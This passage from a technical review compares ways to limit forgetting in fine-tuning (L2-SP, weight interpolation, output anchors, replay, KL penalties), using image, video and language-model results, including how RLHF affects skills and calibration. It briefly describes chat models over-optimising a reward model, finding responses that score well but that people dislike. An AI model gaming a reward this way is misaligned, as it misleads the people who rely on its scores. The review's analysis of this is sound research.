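| Scaffold | DWiSE-FT | 1.616 | 1.110 | 1.173 | 2.306 |
| Size | Interpolation | 2.615 | 1.391 | 0.929 | 2.762 |
| Size | L2-SP | 2.393 | 1.306 | 0.915 | 2.497 |
| Size | DWiSE-FT | 1.488 | 1.113 | 0.913 | 2.539 |

Including the results for 100 examples, DWiSE-FT had a lower error than plain interpolation in 20 of 24 comparisons and a lower error than L2-SP in 15. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The largest by far is for solubility on the size split, where the error fell from 2.615 to 1.488.

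That improvement may come as much from the validation data as from the extra coefficients. The researchers cut the training set to 50 molecules but left the validation set at full size. L2-SP used the validation set only to choose among five values of λ and to decide when to stop training, while DWiSE-FT computed gradients on it. On the size split, which sorts molecules from small to large, the validation molecules are presumably closer in size to the test molecules than the training molecules are. DWiSE-FT could therefore learn something about larger molecules that L2-SP could not. A fairer comparison would give L2-SP some of the validation molecules to train on.

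A developer who has only the two finished models and a reasonable amount of held-out data can still improve on a single α by fitting a few coefficients, which takes little compute. DWiSE-FT fits its coefficients to the new task alone, but a developer could also use the procedure for retention by adding the loss on old-task examples to the validation loss. In the quadratic example, with the two directions in different layers, the fitted coefficients would then give the replay solution without retraining the weights.

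## Image and video models: L2-SP, WiSE-FT and their direct comparisons

L2-SP and WiSE-FT both come from image recognition, and neither was proposed mainly to reduce forgetting. Li and colleagues proposed L2-SP in 2018 to improve accuracy on new tasks with few training images. They fine-tuned ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, from two parents, one trained to classify objects in ImageNet and the other to classify scenes in Places 365. The new tasks were recognising indoor scenes, dog breeds and everyday objects, the last with either 30 or 60 training images per category. The baseline was ordinary weight decay.

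In the table, the model for the scene task starts from the Places parent, and the models for the other tasks start from the ImageNet parent. The last two columns show the percentage-point drop in accuracy on the parent's own task.

| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Parent's task, weight decay | Parent's task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | −24.1 | −5.3 |
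| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | −14.1 | −4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images each | 81.5% | 83.5% | −15.4 | −4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images each | 85.3% | 86.4% | −16.9 | −3.6 |

L2-SP did better on both counts, so these tests showed no trade-off. Its lead on everyday objects shrank from 2.0 points to 1.1 when the number of training images doubled, which suggests that the parent's weights were compensating for limited training data. The penalty added less than 1% to the computation of a training step. Freezing the early layers, a cruder way to preserve the parent's features, improved the weight-decay models but never to the level of L2-SP.

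The comparison probably overstates how much forgetting L2-SP prevents. Weight decay moves the weights away from the parent whether or not the new task requires it, so some of the 14 to 24 points may have been lost because of the baseline's weight decay rather than because the model learned dog breeds.

### Similar and dissimilar data

Li and colleagues also swapped the parents, for instance by fine-tuning the scene network on dog breeds. Accuracy was lower with the less suitable parent, but L2-SP still outperformed weight decay. They concluded that the penalty helps even when the new task isn't very similar to the old one.

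Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), based mostly at Amazon, disputed this in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*. They report that penalties toward the parent do not necessarily help when the new data is unlike the parent's training data, and that plain weight decay can do as well when the training settings are better tuned.

Their experiments with momentum suggest why. Momentum adds a fraction $m$ of the previous update to each new one, so under a steady gradient the weights move $1/(1-m)$ times as far per step. Lowering $m$ from 0.9 to 0 makes the effective step a tenth as long, which tends to leave the model closer to its parent. The table shows error rates for an ImageNet parent fine-tuned with the usual settings and with short steps (no momentum, half the learning rate and no weight decay). The similarity scores come from earlier work that measured how far apart the image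 collections are.

| New dataset | Similarity to ImageNet | Error, usual settings | Error, short steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.619 | 17.2% | 10.1% |
| Birds | 0.563 | 18.1% | 18.4% |
| Cars | 0.560 | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Aircraft | 0.556 | 17.6% | 23.9% |
| Flowers | 0.525 | 3.1% | 6.8% |

Short steps helped a great deal on dogs but hurt on cars, aircraft and flowers. Staying close to the parent avoids overshooting a good solution that lies nearby, but prevents the model from reaching one that lies far away. The similarity score is only a rough guide, since birds and cars differ by just 0.003 but responded quite differently.

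Given the dog result, some of L2-SP's advantage in the 2018 experiments may have come from a baseline with poorly chosen settings. The 7-point improvement from short steps is nearly twice the 3.7 points that L2-SP gained over weight decay, with the same number of training images and a similar network. The dog pictures came from ImageNet, however, so the parent was already well suited to the task. Poor settings also can't explain all of L2-SP's advantage, because on indoor scenes the Amazon group's best error from a Places parent was 20.2%, against 15.8% for L2-SP. But the group's training procedure differed in other ways, and they tried only two momentum values for that parent and dataset.

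They found the penalty least reliable in networks with batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs. A plausible reason is that multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the penalty discourages some changes that don't affect the model's behaviour.

None of this contradicts the last column of the first table, because the dispute is about accuracy on the new task. L2-SP may still preserve old skills on dissimilar data, while limiting new learning more.

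### WiSE-FT and the line between two models

By 2021 the typical parent had changed to models like CLIP, which OpenAI released that year. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It can classify pictures without further training by comparing a picture's vector with the vector for each category name. This is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but often makes it less reliable on other kinds of pictures, such as sketches of the same objects.

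Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolation could reduce this loss while raising ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, accuracy was 4 to 6 points higher than with earlier methods, and on six further shifts the gains ranged from 2 to 23 points. Interpolation also beat standard fine-tuning by 0.8 to 3.3 points on seven ordinary transfer datasets, where retention was not the aim. Because the ImageNet results hardly vary around α = 0.5, a user with no data for choosing α could use the midpoint.

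This is an easier test of interpolation than keeping an unrelated skill, because the old skill and the new task involve recognising the same categories. Only the style or source of the pictures changes.

Interpolation relies on the loss staying low along the straight line between the two models. Suppose both losses are quadratic, with the parent at the minimum for the old task and the fine-tuned model at the minimum for the new one. At α = 0.5 the model is halfway between the two minima, and each excess loss is proportional to the square of the distance from its minimum. The midpoint therefore keeps three quarters of the improvement on the new task and takes only a quarter of the damage on the old one. If there were a ridge of high loss between the models, the midpoint could be worse than either of them at both tasks.

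There was no such ridge for CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues found that, at every α they tried, the mixed model was more accurate on ImageNet and the main shifted tests than the correspondingly weighted average of the two models' accuracies. On each test, some mixture beat both the parent and the derivative. Anchoring with a penalty doesn't depend on the absence of a ridge, since the trainer optimises the anchored model directly instead of using weights that training didn't visit.

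The quality of the interpolated model also depends on how the fine-tuned model was trained and when training stopped. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, obtained consistently better results by fine-tuning CLIP with the same kind of loss used in its original training. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-tuning*, tracked how well CLIP-style models could match bird species outside the training set to written descriptions. In one run, this skill peaked around epoch 20, while accuracy on the training species was highest at epoch 60. Interpolating from the epoch-60 model follows a straight line to the parent, which may not pass close to the epoch-20 model.

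### Open-VCLIP: training the line itself

In *Open-VCLIP*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP to recognise actions in video and compared their method with a penalty for moving away from the parent. They let each part of a frame use information from the frames just before and after it. This adds no parameters, so every weight in the video model still has a counterpart in CLIP to average with. They fine-tuned on Kinetics-400, which has clips of 400 kinds of human action, and tested on three other datasets containing only or mostly unfamiliar categories.

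| Zero-shot accuracy, CLIP ViT-B/16 | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | New classes in Kinetics-600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, frame by frame | 74.2% | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.7% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Open-VCLIP | 83.5% | 53.2% | 73.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model something general about video, since accuracy rose on two of the three tests. But it lowered accuracy on the new Kinetics classes, while Open-VCLIP raised it.

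The method doesn't leave the low-loss line to chance. At each step it measures the training loss both at the current weights and at a random point between them and the parent:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{C}{\alpha}\,L_{\text{new}}\big((1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta\big), \qquad \alpha \sim \text{Uniform}(0.4,\,1)$$

with $C = 0.5$. Differentiating the second term with respect to θ produces a factor of α, which the $1/\alpha$ cancels, so the mixed model's gradient enters with the same coefficient wherever the random point falls. Training in this way looks for a derivative that still does well at the new task after interpolation. Weng and colleagues then average the checkpoints saved during the run and interpolate that average with CLIP.

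For comparison, the Open-VCLIP paper fine-tuned the same video model with a penalty on its ℓ2 distance from CLIP, using several strengths. Open-VCLIP had the better trade-off curve between accuracy on Kinetics-400 and accuracy on each of the three tests. The paper could not test EWC because OpenAI never released the data needed to estimate which weights were important.

The penalty also took more compute to explore. Wu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Building an Open-Vocabulary Video CLIP Model with Better Architectures, Optimization and Data*, an extended version of the same work, point out that one Open-VCLIP run produces a whole curve of models, while each penalty strength requires full retraining. Here, retraining took 22 epochs on eight GPUs. Each Open-VCLIP step computes the loss twice, so its single run should take roughly as much compute as two ordinary ones, which would still be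 less than trying three or more penalty strengths.

Because α can be chosen after training, the same training run could serve both a search tool and an action classifier. At α = 0.5, the model's accuracy on Kinetics-400 was 78.9%, and in a separate video search test it ranked the right clip first for 31.3% of text queries, about the same as CLIP's 31.1%. At α = 0.3, the search score rose to 33.2% and Kinetics accuracy fell to 73.4%.

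However, this experiment doesn't show whether a penalty works better than interpolation alone. Open-VCLIP combines training along the line, checkpoint averaging and interpolation, and removing either of the first two made its curve clearly worse. The penalised models used none of the three, and neither version of the paper compares them with plain interpolation of an ordinarily fine-tuned model.

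Another baseline froze all of CLIP's original weights and trained only small added modules called adapters. Its accuracy on the new Kinetics classes was 60.2%, compared with 68.1% for CLIP and 65.9% after fine-tuning the whole image encoder. The adapter model lost more of CLIP's accuracy on these classes even though the original weights had not changed, so staying close to the parent's weights evidently did not guarantee similar behaviour.

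### Anchoring a video model's outputs

*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) directly compared interpolation with two kinds of anchor, using the same training recipe. The parent was Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an open model that turns a video clip or a sentence into a vector, so a search can find the clip whose vector is closest to the query's. The model handles queries about what is visible well but is poor at direction. It gives nearly identical vectors to a clip of a hand pushing a cup and the same clip played backwards.

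They fine-tuned it on about 24,000 clips, using reversed and shuffled copies as wrong answers. The anchor, which they call a keep loss, is a distillation anchor on the final vectors. For a clip $x$ with vector $v_\theta(x)$, it adds

$$\beta\,\big[1-\cos\big(v_\theta(x),\,v_{\theta_0}(x)\big)\big]$$

and does the same for the text. It uses only the training clips and queries, so it needs no replay data.

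All results in the table use LoRA and the same task loss. General retrieval is the percentage of queries for which the right clip ranks first, averaged over six benchmarks. RTime Hard is the same measure when the collection also contains a reversed copy of each clip. The last two columns show how well the model separates opposite actions in Charades and EPIC, two datasets it wasn't trained on.

| Method | General retrieval | RTime Hard | Charades | EPIC |
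|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 58.4 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| No anchor | 54.7 | 57.8 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| L2-SP | 56.6 | 56.4 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Output anchor, β = 3 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Output anchor, β = 10 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.75 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 73.4 |

Interpolation at α = 0.5 beat the stronger output anchor on every measure. The weaker anchor, with a general score of 58.1, was more competitive. Results at the two values of α suggest that an interpolated model with the same general score would score about 60.7 on RTime Hard, 69.6 on Charades and 72.0 on EPIC. That is 1.5 points better than the weaker anchor on RTime Hard, level on Charades and 1.4 points worse on EPIC. Neither interpolation nor output anchoring has a clear lead, and L2-SP is behind both.

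Oyama and colleagues' main model scored 58.4, 63.2, 72.4 and 75.3 on the same four measures. It used the output anchor with β = 10 and an extra task loss that pushes each clip's vector away from that of its own reversed copy. These scores are above the interpolation curve in the table, but most of the advantage came from the extra task loss. The researchers also trained a model with the extra loss and no anchor, then interpolated it. At equal general retrieval, the anchored model was ahead of this one by only 0.4 points on RTime Hard, 0.3 on Charades and 0.9 on EPIC, all within or at the edge of the uncertainty. Anchoring therefore reached in one training run about the same point that interpolation reached after training.

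β and α were chosen using test results, so the exact scores may be slightly optimistic for both methods. The anchor settings performed almost the same on 450 held-out clips, which suggests the choice of β wasn't critical.

### Training all the weights

Training all the language model's weights caused more forgetting than using LoRA. General retrieval fell by 8.3 points without an anchor, compared with 3.7 for LoRA.

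| Method, all weights | General retrieval | RTime Hard | Charades | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 50.1 | 59.7 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.25 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Output anchor and extra task loss | 57.5 | 64.2 | 72.3 | 75.2 |

The midpoint between the parent and the derivative recovered 6.6 of the 8.3 lost points and scored higher than both models on RTime Hard. Interpolation therefore still worked well, even though the weights had moved nearly eight times as far as with LoRA. Matching the parent's general retrieval required a smaller α, which lost some accuracy on the new skills.

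The anchored model has a small lead here, but it was also trained with the extra task loss, and the interpolated models weren't. No full-weight run used the extra loss without the anchor, so the source of the lead is unknown. The LoRA results suggest that much of the lead comes from the extra loss. L2-SP has no full-weight result.

The saving from interpolation was also smaller than in the Open-VCLIP case. A LoRA run took 5.5 hours on one GPU, and a full set of tests took about 2 hours. Testing three values of α therefore took longer than training another LoRA model. Trying a new β still takes longer than trying a new α, about 7.5 hours compared with 2, because it requires both training and testing, but counting only training runs would greatly overstate the difference. Interpolation saves more time with full-weight fine-tuning, where a run took 14.4 hours.

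### Why L2-SP fell behind

L2-SP kept the weights closest to the parent. Its LoRA update had a norm of 0.37, compared with 2.14 without an anchor, 1.07 for interpolation at the midpoint and 2.10 for the output anchor. But its clips were the least similar to the parent's of the three methods, with an average cosine similarity between the clips' vectors of 0.90, compared with 0.94 for interpolation and 0.99 for the output anchor. With the output anchor, the weights moved almost as far as in unanchored training, but in a different direction.

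Across 82 models, general retrieval correlated at 0.92 with the similarity of the output vectors to the parent's, and at −0.47 with the distance the weights had moved. Interpolation followed the same pattern, though it kept slightly more general retrieval than its output similarity predicted. This makes the similar results of interpolation and an output anchor less surprising, since both brought the outputs back toward the parent's. L2-SP did so less effectively for the amount of new learning it gave up.

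Weight distance can still be useful within a single method. Onda and colleagues found that the farther a CLIP model's weights moved after its held-out skill had peaked, the more of that skill it tended to lose. In an ordinary run, the weights and outputs drift together. This relationship does not hold across runs with different anchors, so weight distance is not a reliable way to choose between them.

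The L2-SP result deserves some caution because Oyama and colleagues tried only two strengths, a factor of ten apart. In a single-seed comparison, the two differed by 0.4 points in general retrieval. They also applied the penalty as weight decay on the two LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, rather than penalising the size of their product $BA$, which is the actual change to the model. A search over more strengths with the original formula might narrow the gap, but L2-SP would have to improve on every measure at once to match the weaker output anchor.

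The output anchor did not protect everything either. When the researchers removed the general-purpose videos from the training data, it still held general retrieval at 57.4, compared with 49.7 with neither the anchor nor the extra task loss. But on a Charades test of distinguishing an action from unrelated ones, the parent scored 29.8 and the anchored model 27.6, and adding the extra task loss lowered this to 24.7. Yet the average over the six general benchmarks had not fallen.

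## Preference training of OpenLLaMA-3B: averaging compared with penalties and replay

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on people's judgments of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a larger set, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

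The last stage caused the model to lose some of its older abilities. It did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax.

InstructGPT used two anchors, a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation and replayed pre-training text to reduce the alignment tax. A reward model only approximates human preferences, so a chat model that trains against it for too long can find responses that score well but that people don't like. Replay greatly reduced the drop in scores on the public tests and made little difference to how often the contractors preferred the model's answers. The larger models with replay did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

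### Setting up the comparison

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared interpolation with both of these anchors and several others. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, because it takes little compute to train and its pre-training data is public, so they could replay that data. They first fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to produce the parent for this experiment. They then applied preference training, using a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, to produce the derivative.

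The main training method was rejection sampling. In each round, the chat model writes 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picks the best response to each, and the chat model trains on those 2,048 responses. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Common-sense accuracy improved at first and then fell.

For most of the anchors, the researchers didn't repeat this whole process but fine-tuned the parent, with the anchor added, on the winning responses from an unanchored run. The anchored models learned from fixed answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

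| Method | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| L1 penalty, on the absolute change in each weight | Five strengths, 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Five strengths, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Distillation, on output probabilities | Three strengths, 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Moving average, following a method called Elastic Reset | Not listed |
| Interpolation | α from 0 to 1 |

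### The trade-off curves

Lin and colleagues plotted reward against reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Interpolation had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the others. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) also reports that interpolating after RLHF lowers both the tax and the reward.

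The range of scores differed greatly among the three tests. Translation scores ranged from roughly 5 to 30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Reading comprehension scores ranged from about 11 to 18 on a 100-point scale. Common-sense accuracy varied by less than two percentage points across all the methods and settings, so outscoring another method on that test means much less than outscoring it on translation.

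The search over settings favoured interpolation somewhat, since each point on a penalty's curve needed another training run. The three distillation strengths are a factor of 100 apart, and a value between them might have done better. This is less of a concern for the L2 penalty, because its five strengths lie within a factor of ten.

The scoring may also have missed a benefit of some anchors. Lin and colleagues scored the models with their own reward model, apparently the same one that had selected the training responses. If an anchor prevented over-optimisation, people might prefer the anchored model's answers even though the reward model did not, and the experiment could not detect this.

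### Replay won on reading but lost on translation

In the replay experiment, the researchers added between a quarter and four times as much pre-training text as preference data. Replay beat interpolation on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation, even though interpolation needs no old data. Those two losses go against the quadratic model, in which exact replay can never lose to interpolation.

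Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover everything the model had learned. They put its share of the pre-training data at about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but their own figures give 0.13% (four times 400 million tokens, out of 1.2 trillion).

The size of the replay sample is probably not the whole problem, because a larger random sample would have the same mixture of text. A random sample of 1.6 billion tokens should represent the average pre-training text fairly well, but French-to-English translation is presumably a small part of that text. Replay protects the average loss, which can stay low while a rare skill gets much worse.

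The choice of replayed text may matter too. The researchers replayed only pre-training text, but the parent had also learned from ShareGPT how to respond to requests, and some of its test performance may have depended on that. Replaying ShareGPT conversations, or the parent's own answers to translation requests, would have rehearsed the parent's abilities more directly.

### A weak KL penalty followed by averaging

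Lin and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately, with PPO, and plotted only reading comprehension. They tried penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, some with LoRA and some without. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but interpolation had a much better trade-off curve.

In theory, averaging and a KL penalty should give similar results, because interpolating an ideal KL-trained model with its parent approximates training with a stronger penalty. But PPO didn't reach that ideal here. With a penalty below 0.05, training collapsed before the reward peaked, and the researchers had to run PPO with three random seeds and keep the best model. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (2024) offers another explanation for the difference, that a KL penalty toward a frozen starting model restricts the search for better responses.

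Part of the gap may also arise because the KL penalty applies only on preference prompts, while interpolation affects the answers to every kind of prompt, including reading tests.

The test also didn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. PPO needed some penalty to remain stable, so the model that Lin and colleagues interpolated had presumably been trained with one. Their result supports using a weak penalty and then averaging, rather than relying on a strong penalty alone.

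### The feature-diversity argument

Lin and colleagues argue that averaging works well because the two models use different features. Suppose two classifiers each use $n$ features to identify an object, $n_o of which they share. Each feature indicates the correct class with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random class. If the classifiers use different features, combining them gives more independent evidence, and their errors are less likely to coincide.

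In this model, accuracy is an increasing function of a signal-to-noise ratio $s$. A single classifier has

$$s = (1-p)\sqrt{n}$$

and the paper gives the average of two classifiers for the same classes

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}$$

Averaging raises $s$ by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ when the two classifiers share no features, and makes no difference when their features are identical. If the two tasks have no classes in common, one classifier's features provide no evidence about the other's classes, so averaging doesn't improve either task. By this argument, the gains should be largest when the tasks are similar and the features are different.

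The proof assumes a single linear layer, an equal mixture, little noise and features that don't interfere with one another, which are large simplifications for a 26-layer language model. Feature overlap is a bigger problem. The predicted gain almost disappears if $n_o$ is close to $n$, and a fine-tuned model inherits most of its features from its parent.

The published formula also describes averaging the two models' outputs, which isn't the same as averaging their weights. Lin and colleagues define the averaged model as one that averages both the feature selectors and the classifier weights. A shared feature then counts double in each, so its contribution is four times that of an unshared feature. Adding up the signal and the noise on this definition gives

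$$s = \frac{(1-p)(2n+2n_o)}{\sqrt{2n+14n_o}}$$

Here is the difference for $n = 20$, leaving out the common factor of $1-p$. A single classifier scores 4.47.

| Shared features | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 4.77 |
| 10 | 5.16 | 4.47 |
| 15 | 4.78 | 4.43 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Once the classifiers share half their features, averaging the weights no longer helps, and with more overlap it hurts slightly. The theory gives little reason to expect a gain from averaging a model with its own parent.

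### Averaging one part of the network

The researchers also predicted that averaging would help most in the early layers. These layers handle basic features, such as representations of words, that are useful for both chat and translation, and the prediction assumes that averaging helps similar tasks most.

To test this, they divided the network into input layers (1 to 8), middle layers (9 to 17) and output layers (18 to 26). They averaged one part with the parent and kept the derivative's weights in the other two. Averaging the input layers improved both reading comprehension and reward. It also improved both in models trained by PPO and by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

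The result agrees with the prediction, but it has a simpler explanation. Preference training may have changed the early layers in ways that did nothing for the reward, and averaging removed some of those changes. If so, freezing the early layers during training might work just as well. Lin and Sun's good result from training only the top 16 layers offers some support for this. Lin and colleagues did not use frozen early layers as a baseline.

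### Heterogeneous averaging

The layer test suggests that a single α is not best for the whole network. Heterogeneous model averaging uses a separate α for each of the three parts, chosen to maximize reward for a given average α. The method resembles DWiSE-FT, which fits one coefficient per layer for molecular models, except that heterogeneous model averaging holds the average fixed.

To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues generated answers with the fine-tuned model and kept about 2,000 that had high rewards. They adjusted the three coefficients to make those answers as probable as possible. If the coefficients' average were not fixed, this would tend to push every coefficient toward 1, because the fine-tuned model wrote the answers. The procedure needs no examples of the old tasks.

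Heterogeneous averaging gave a better trade-off curve than plain averaging for rejection sampling and DPO. Three parts worked better than six or nine. With more parts, reward rose but reading comprehension fell, which suggests the extra coefficients overfitted the reward.

In a related experiment, the researchers used an existing method, AdaMerging, to choose a separate coefficient for each of the 26 layers from labelled examples of one old ability, reading comprehension. The resulting models did poorly on common sense. A developer who tunes a mixture on old-task data therefore needs either data for every ability that matters or very few coefficients.

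Lin and colleagues also applied heterogeneous averaging to two 7-billion-parameter chat models that other developers had trained with DPO. The win rate is the share of a model's responses that GPT-4 rated above its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user instructions.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β, original | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, original | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
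| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight differences favour averaging, but most are small. The clearest gains are in reading comprehension, at 1.5 and 1.3 points. The table has no column for plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much the separate coefficients contributed. But in a separate plot for Zephyr-7B-β, with a smaller model as the judge, heterogeneous averaging does better than plain averaging.

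Lin and colleagues' tests probably understate how much ability a model can lose in preference training, because they did not include mathematics. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B had lost most of its score on school maths problems through DPO.

### Which model gets 20%?

The paper recommends a ratio of 0.2, which Lin and colleagues found reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. In their formula the ratio is the fine-tuned model's share, as α is here. The recommended model would then be 80% parent, and it would be surprising if so little of the preference training kept all of the reward.

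The paper's plots suggest that the ratio is the parent's share. Mixtures with ratios between 0.1 and 0.4 have rewards of roughly 6.6 to 7.0, near the top of the range of about 5 to 7 across all methods. If those ratios were the derivative's share, the models would be close to the parent and their rewards should be near the bottom. The Zephyr results also suggest this, since a model that was 80% parent would be unlikely to beat the fully trained one on win rate.

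The recommendation most likely means α = 0.8 in this report's notation. Anyone applying it should test both α = 0.8 and α = 0.2, because a model at 0.2 could lose most of its preference training.

### Interpolation and overconfidence

Preference training can damage a model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, studied calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, and a perfect score is zero.

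They interpolated between the pre-trained and final versions of open models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Because the parent is the raw pre-trained model, mixing it back in dilutes instruction tuning as well as preference training. Lin and colleagues instead used a parent that could already follow instructions.

Post-training made every model much more overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, Gemma-3-12B's calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53 and its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to more than 90%, but their accuracy changed little.

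Interpolation recovered part of this loss. At α = 0.4, Gemma-3-12B scored 44.2% on MMLU-Pro, higher than either the parent or the fine-tuned model, and its calibration error was 0.22. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the best mixture was also about 4 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model. Hu and colleagues found that a mixture predicted the spread of people's answers to survey and behavioural questions better than either model did. The mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the parent and 18.2 for the fine-tuned model.

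However, the mixture that was best at the exam was much worse than the derivative at following instructions. At α = 0.4, the Gemma-3-12B mixture scored 41% on obeying explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count, compared with 77% for the derivative, and 39% on hard maths problems, compared with 56%. Hu and colleagues' description of such mixtures as better than the derivative on both accuracy and calibration is true for the exam but not for a chat model as a whole.

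Mixing in a smaller share of the parent might be more practical. Each cell below gives the derivative's result, then the result at α = 0.9. These mixtures lie on an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the two methods gave nearly the same results for Gemma-3-12B.

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Following instructions | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
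| Gemma-3-12B | 39.8% → 41.4% | 0.53 → 0.43 | 77.1% → 76.2% | 55.8% → 55.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8% → 49.8% | 0.48 → 0.34 | 80.6% → 77.6% | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% → 45.0% | 0.45 → 0.28 | 71.4% → 56.8% | 49.0% → 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7% → 37.7% | 0.19 → 0.06 | 73.0% → 39.2% | 19.9% → 15.3% |

This is a good trade for the Gemma models, but mixing in 10% of the parent cut Llama's instruction-following almost in half. A developer can't safely carry any value of α over from one model family to another.

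Scores also don't always change smoothly with α. When Hu and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B along the straight line, its instruction-following score was 50% at α = 0.5, 33% at 0.6 and 57% at 0.9. A developer who tested only a few values could miss the drop at 0.6. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (2026), which covers sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, also reports that merging can degrade a model's text even when its overall performance seems to improve.

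If calibrated probabilities are the only goal, temperature scaling is a safer choice because it doesn't change the weights, so it wouldn't cause the losses in the last two columns. It divides the logits by a constant, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its top-ranked answer. Hu and colleagues correctly object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy.

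### Safety is on the other side of the trade-off

When fine-tuning on maths problems weakens a model's refusals, interpolating back toward the parent can restore them. In preference training, however, the fine-tuned model has learned to be harmless, and the parent has had less safety training or none. Interpolation may then recover a lost ability by undoing some of the safety training.

Lin and colleagues trained on data about harmlessness but did not test whether the averaged models still refused harmful requests. A high average reward doesn't show that they did, because good answers to ordinary questions can offset bad answers to dangerous ones.

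Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hateful and harmless statements, interpolating 10% of the way back to the parent (α = 0.9) lowered Gemma-3-12B's safety score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.8 to 58.1. This removed most of the measured safety benefit of post-training, although Gemma still followed instructions almost as well as before.

The test may partly explain this sudden fall. ToxiGen was designed for detecting hate speech, and Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 for every α from 0 to 0.5, as it would if the model gave the same answer to every item. The mixed models may therefore have stopped judging the statements properly, and the drop may not indicate how often they would write something hateful.

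The other test, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a lower score is safer. Scores changed little. Qwen's mixture at α = 0.7 did slightly worse than its parent on both tests, scoring 58.3 against 60.3 on ToxiGen and 62.5 against 60.8 on WMDP. These results don't quite support Hu and colleagues' argument that a mixture is at least as safe as its parent, which anyone can already download. The differences are small, but they show that a mixture's safety need not lie between that of its two endpoints.

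## Continued pre-training of large open-weight models: Thomson and Jupiter-N

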